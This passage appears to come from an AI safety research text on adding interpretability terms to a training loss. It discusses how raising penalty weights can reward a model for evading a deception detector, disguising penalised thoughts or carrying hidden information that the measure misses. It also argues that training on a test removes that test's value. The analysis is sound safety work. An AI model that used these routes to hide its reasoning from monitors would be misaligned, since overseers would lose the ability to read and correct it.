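Raising λ can stop the task loss from outweighing the constraint, but it also increases the pressure to evade a detector. Similarly, a multiplier that rises until an input complies increases the reward for any bypass that the interpretability term doesn't measure. The stronger remedies in this section could therefore turn a visible failure into a hidden one, especially when the measure is as easy to satisfy as concept accuracy. Yes-or-no concepts and other hard constraints carry less of this risk because they remove a path instead of penalising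 its use.

Byrnes's exception doesn't apply to most interpretability terms, because it requires that the training signal leave the part being read unchanged, and an interpretability term is meant to change that part. Nanda's condition, that a model needs another good way to do the task, applies much better. It is close to the requirement that g(x) be small, and both are reasons to improve the readable route rather than increase the penalty.

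The objection also depends on what the loss term penalises. A deception detector penalises particular thoughts, so training can lower the loss by disguising them. A sparsity penalty or a concept loss doesn't target particular thoughts, so disguising them doesn't lower the loss, although carrying extra hidden information still may.

Mowshowitz's concern about losing the test applies in both cases. If a team trains on concept accuracy, high concept accuracy is no longer strong evidence that the concepts produce the answers. The team needs a test that training did not optimise for, such as cutting the side channel on hard inputs. If it also adds that test to the loss, as Debot and Marra do, it will need another one.
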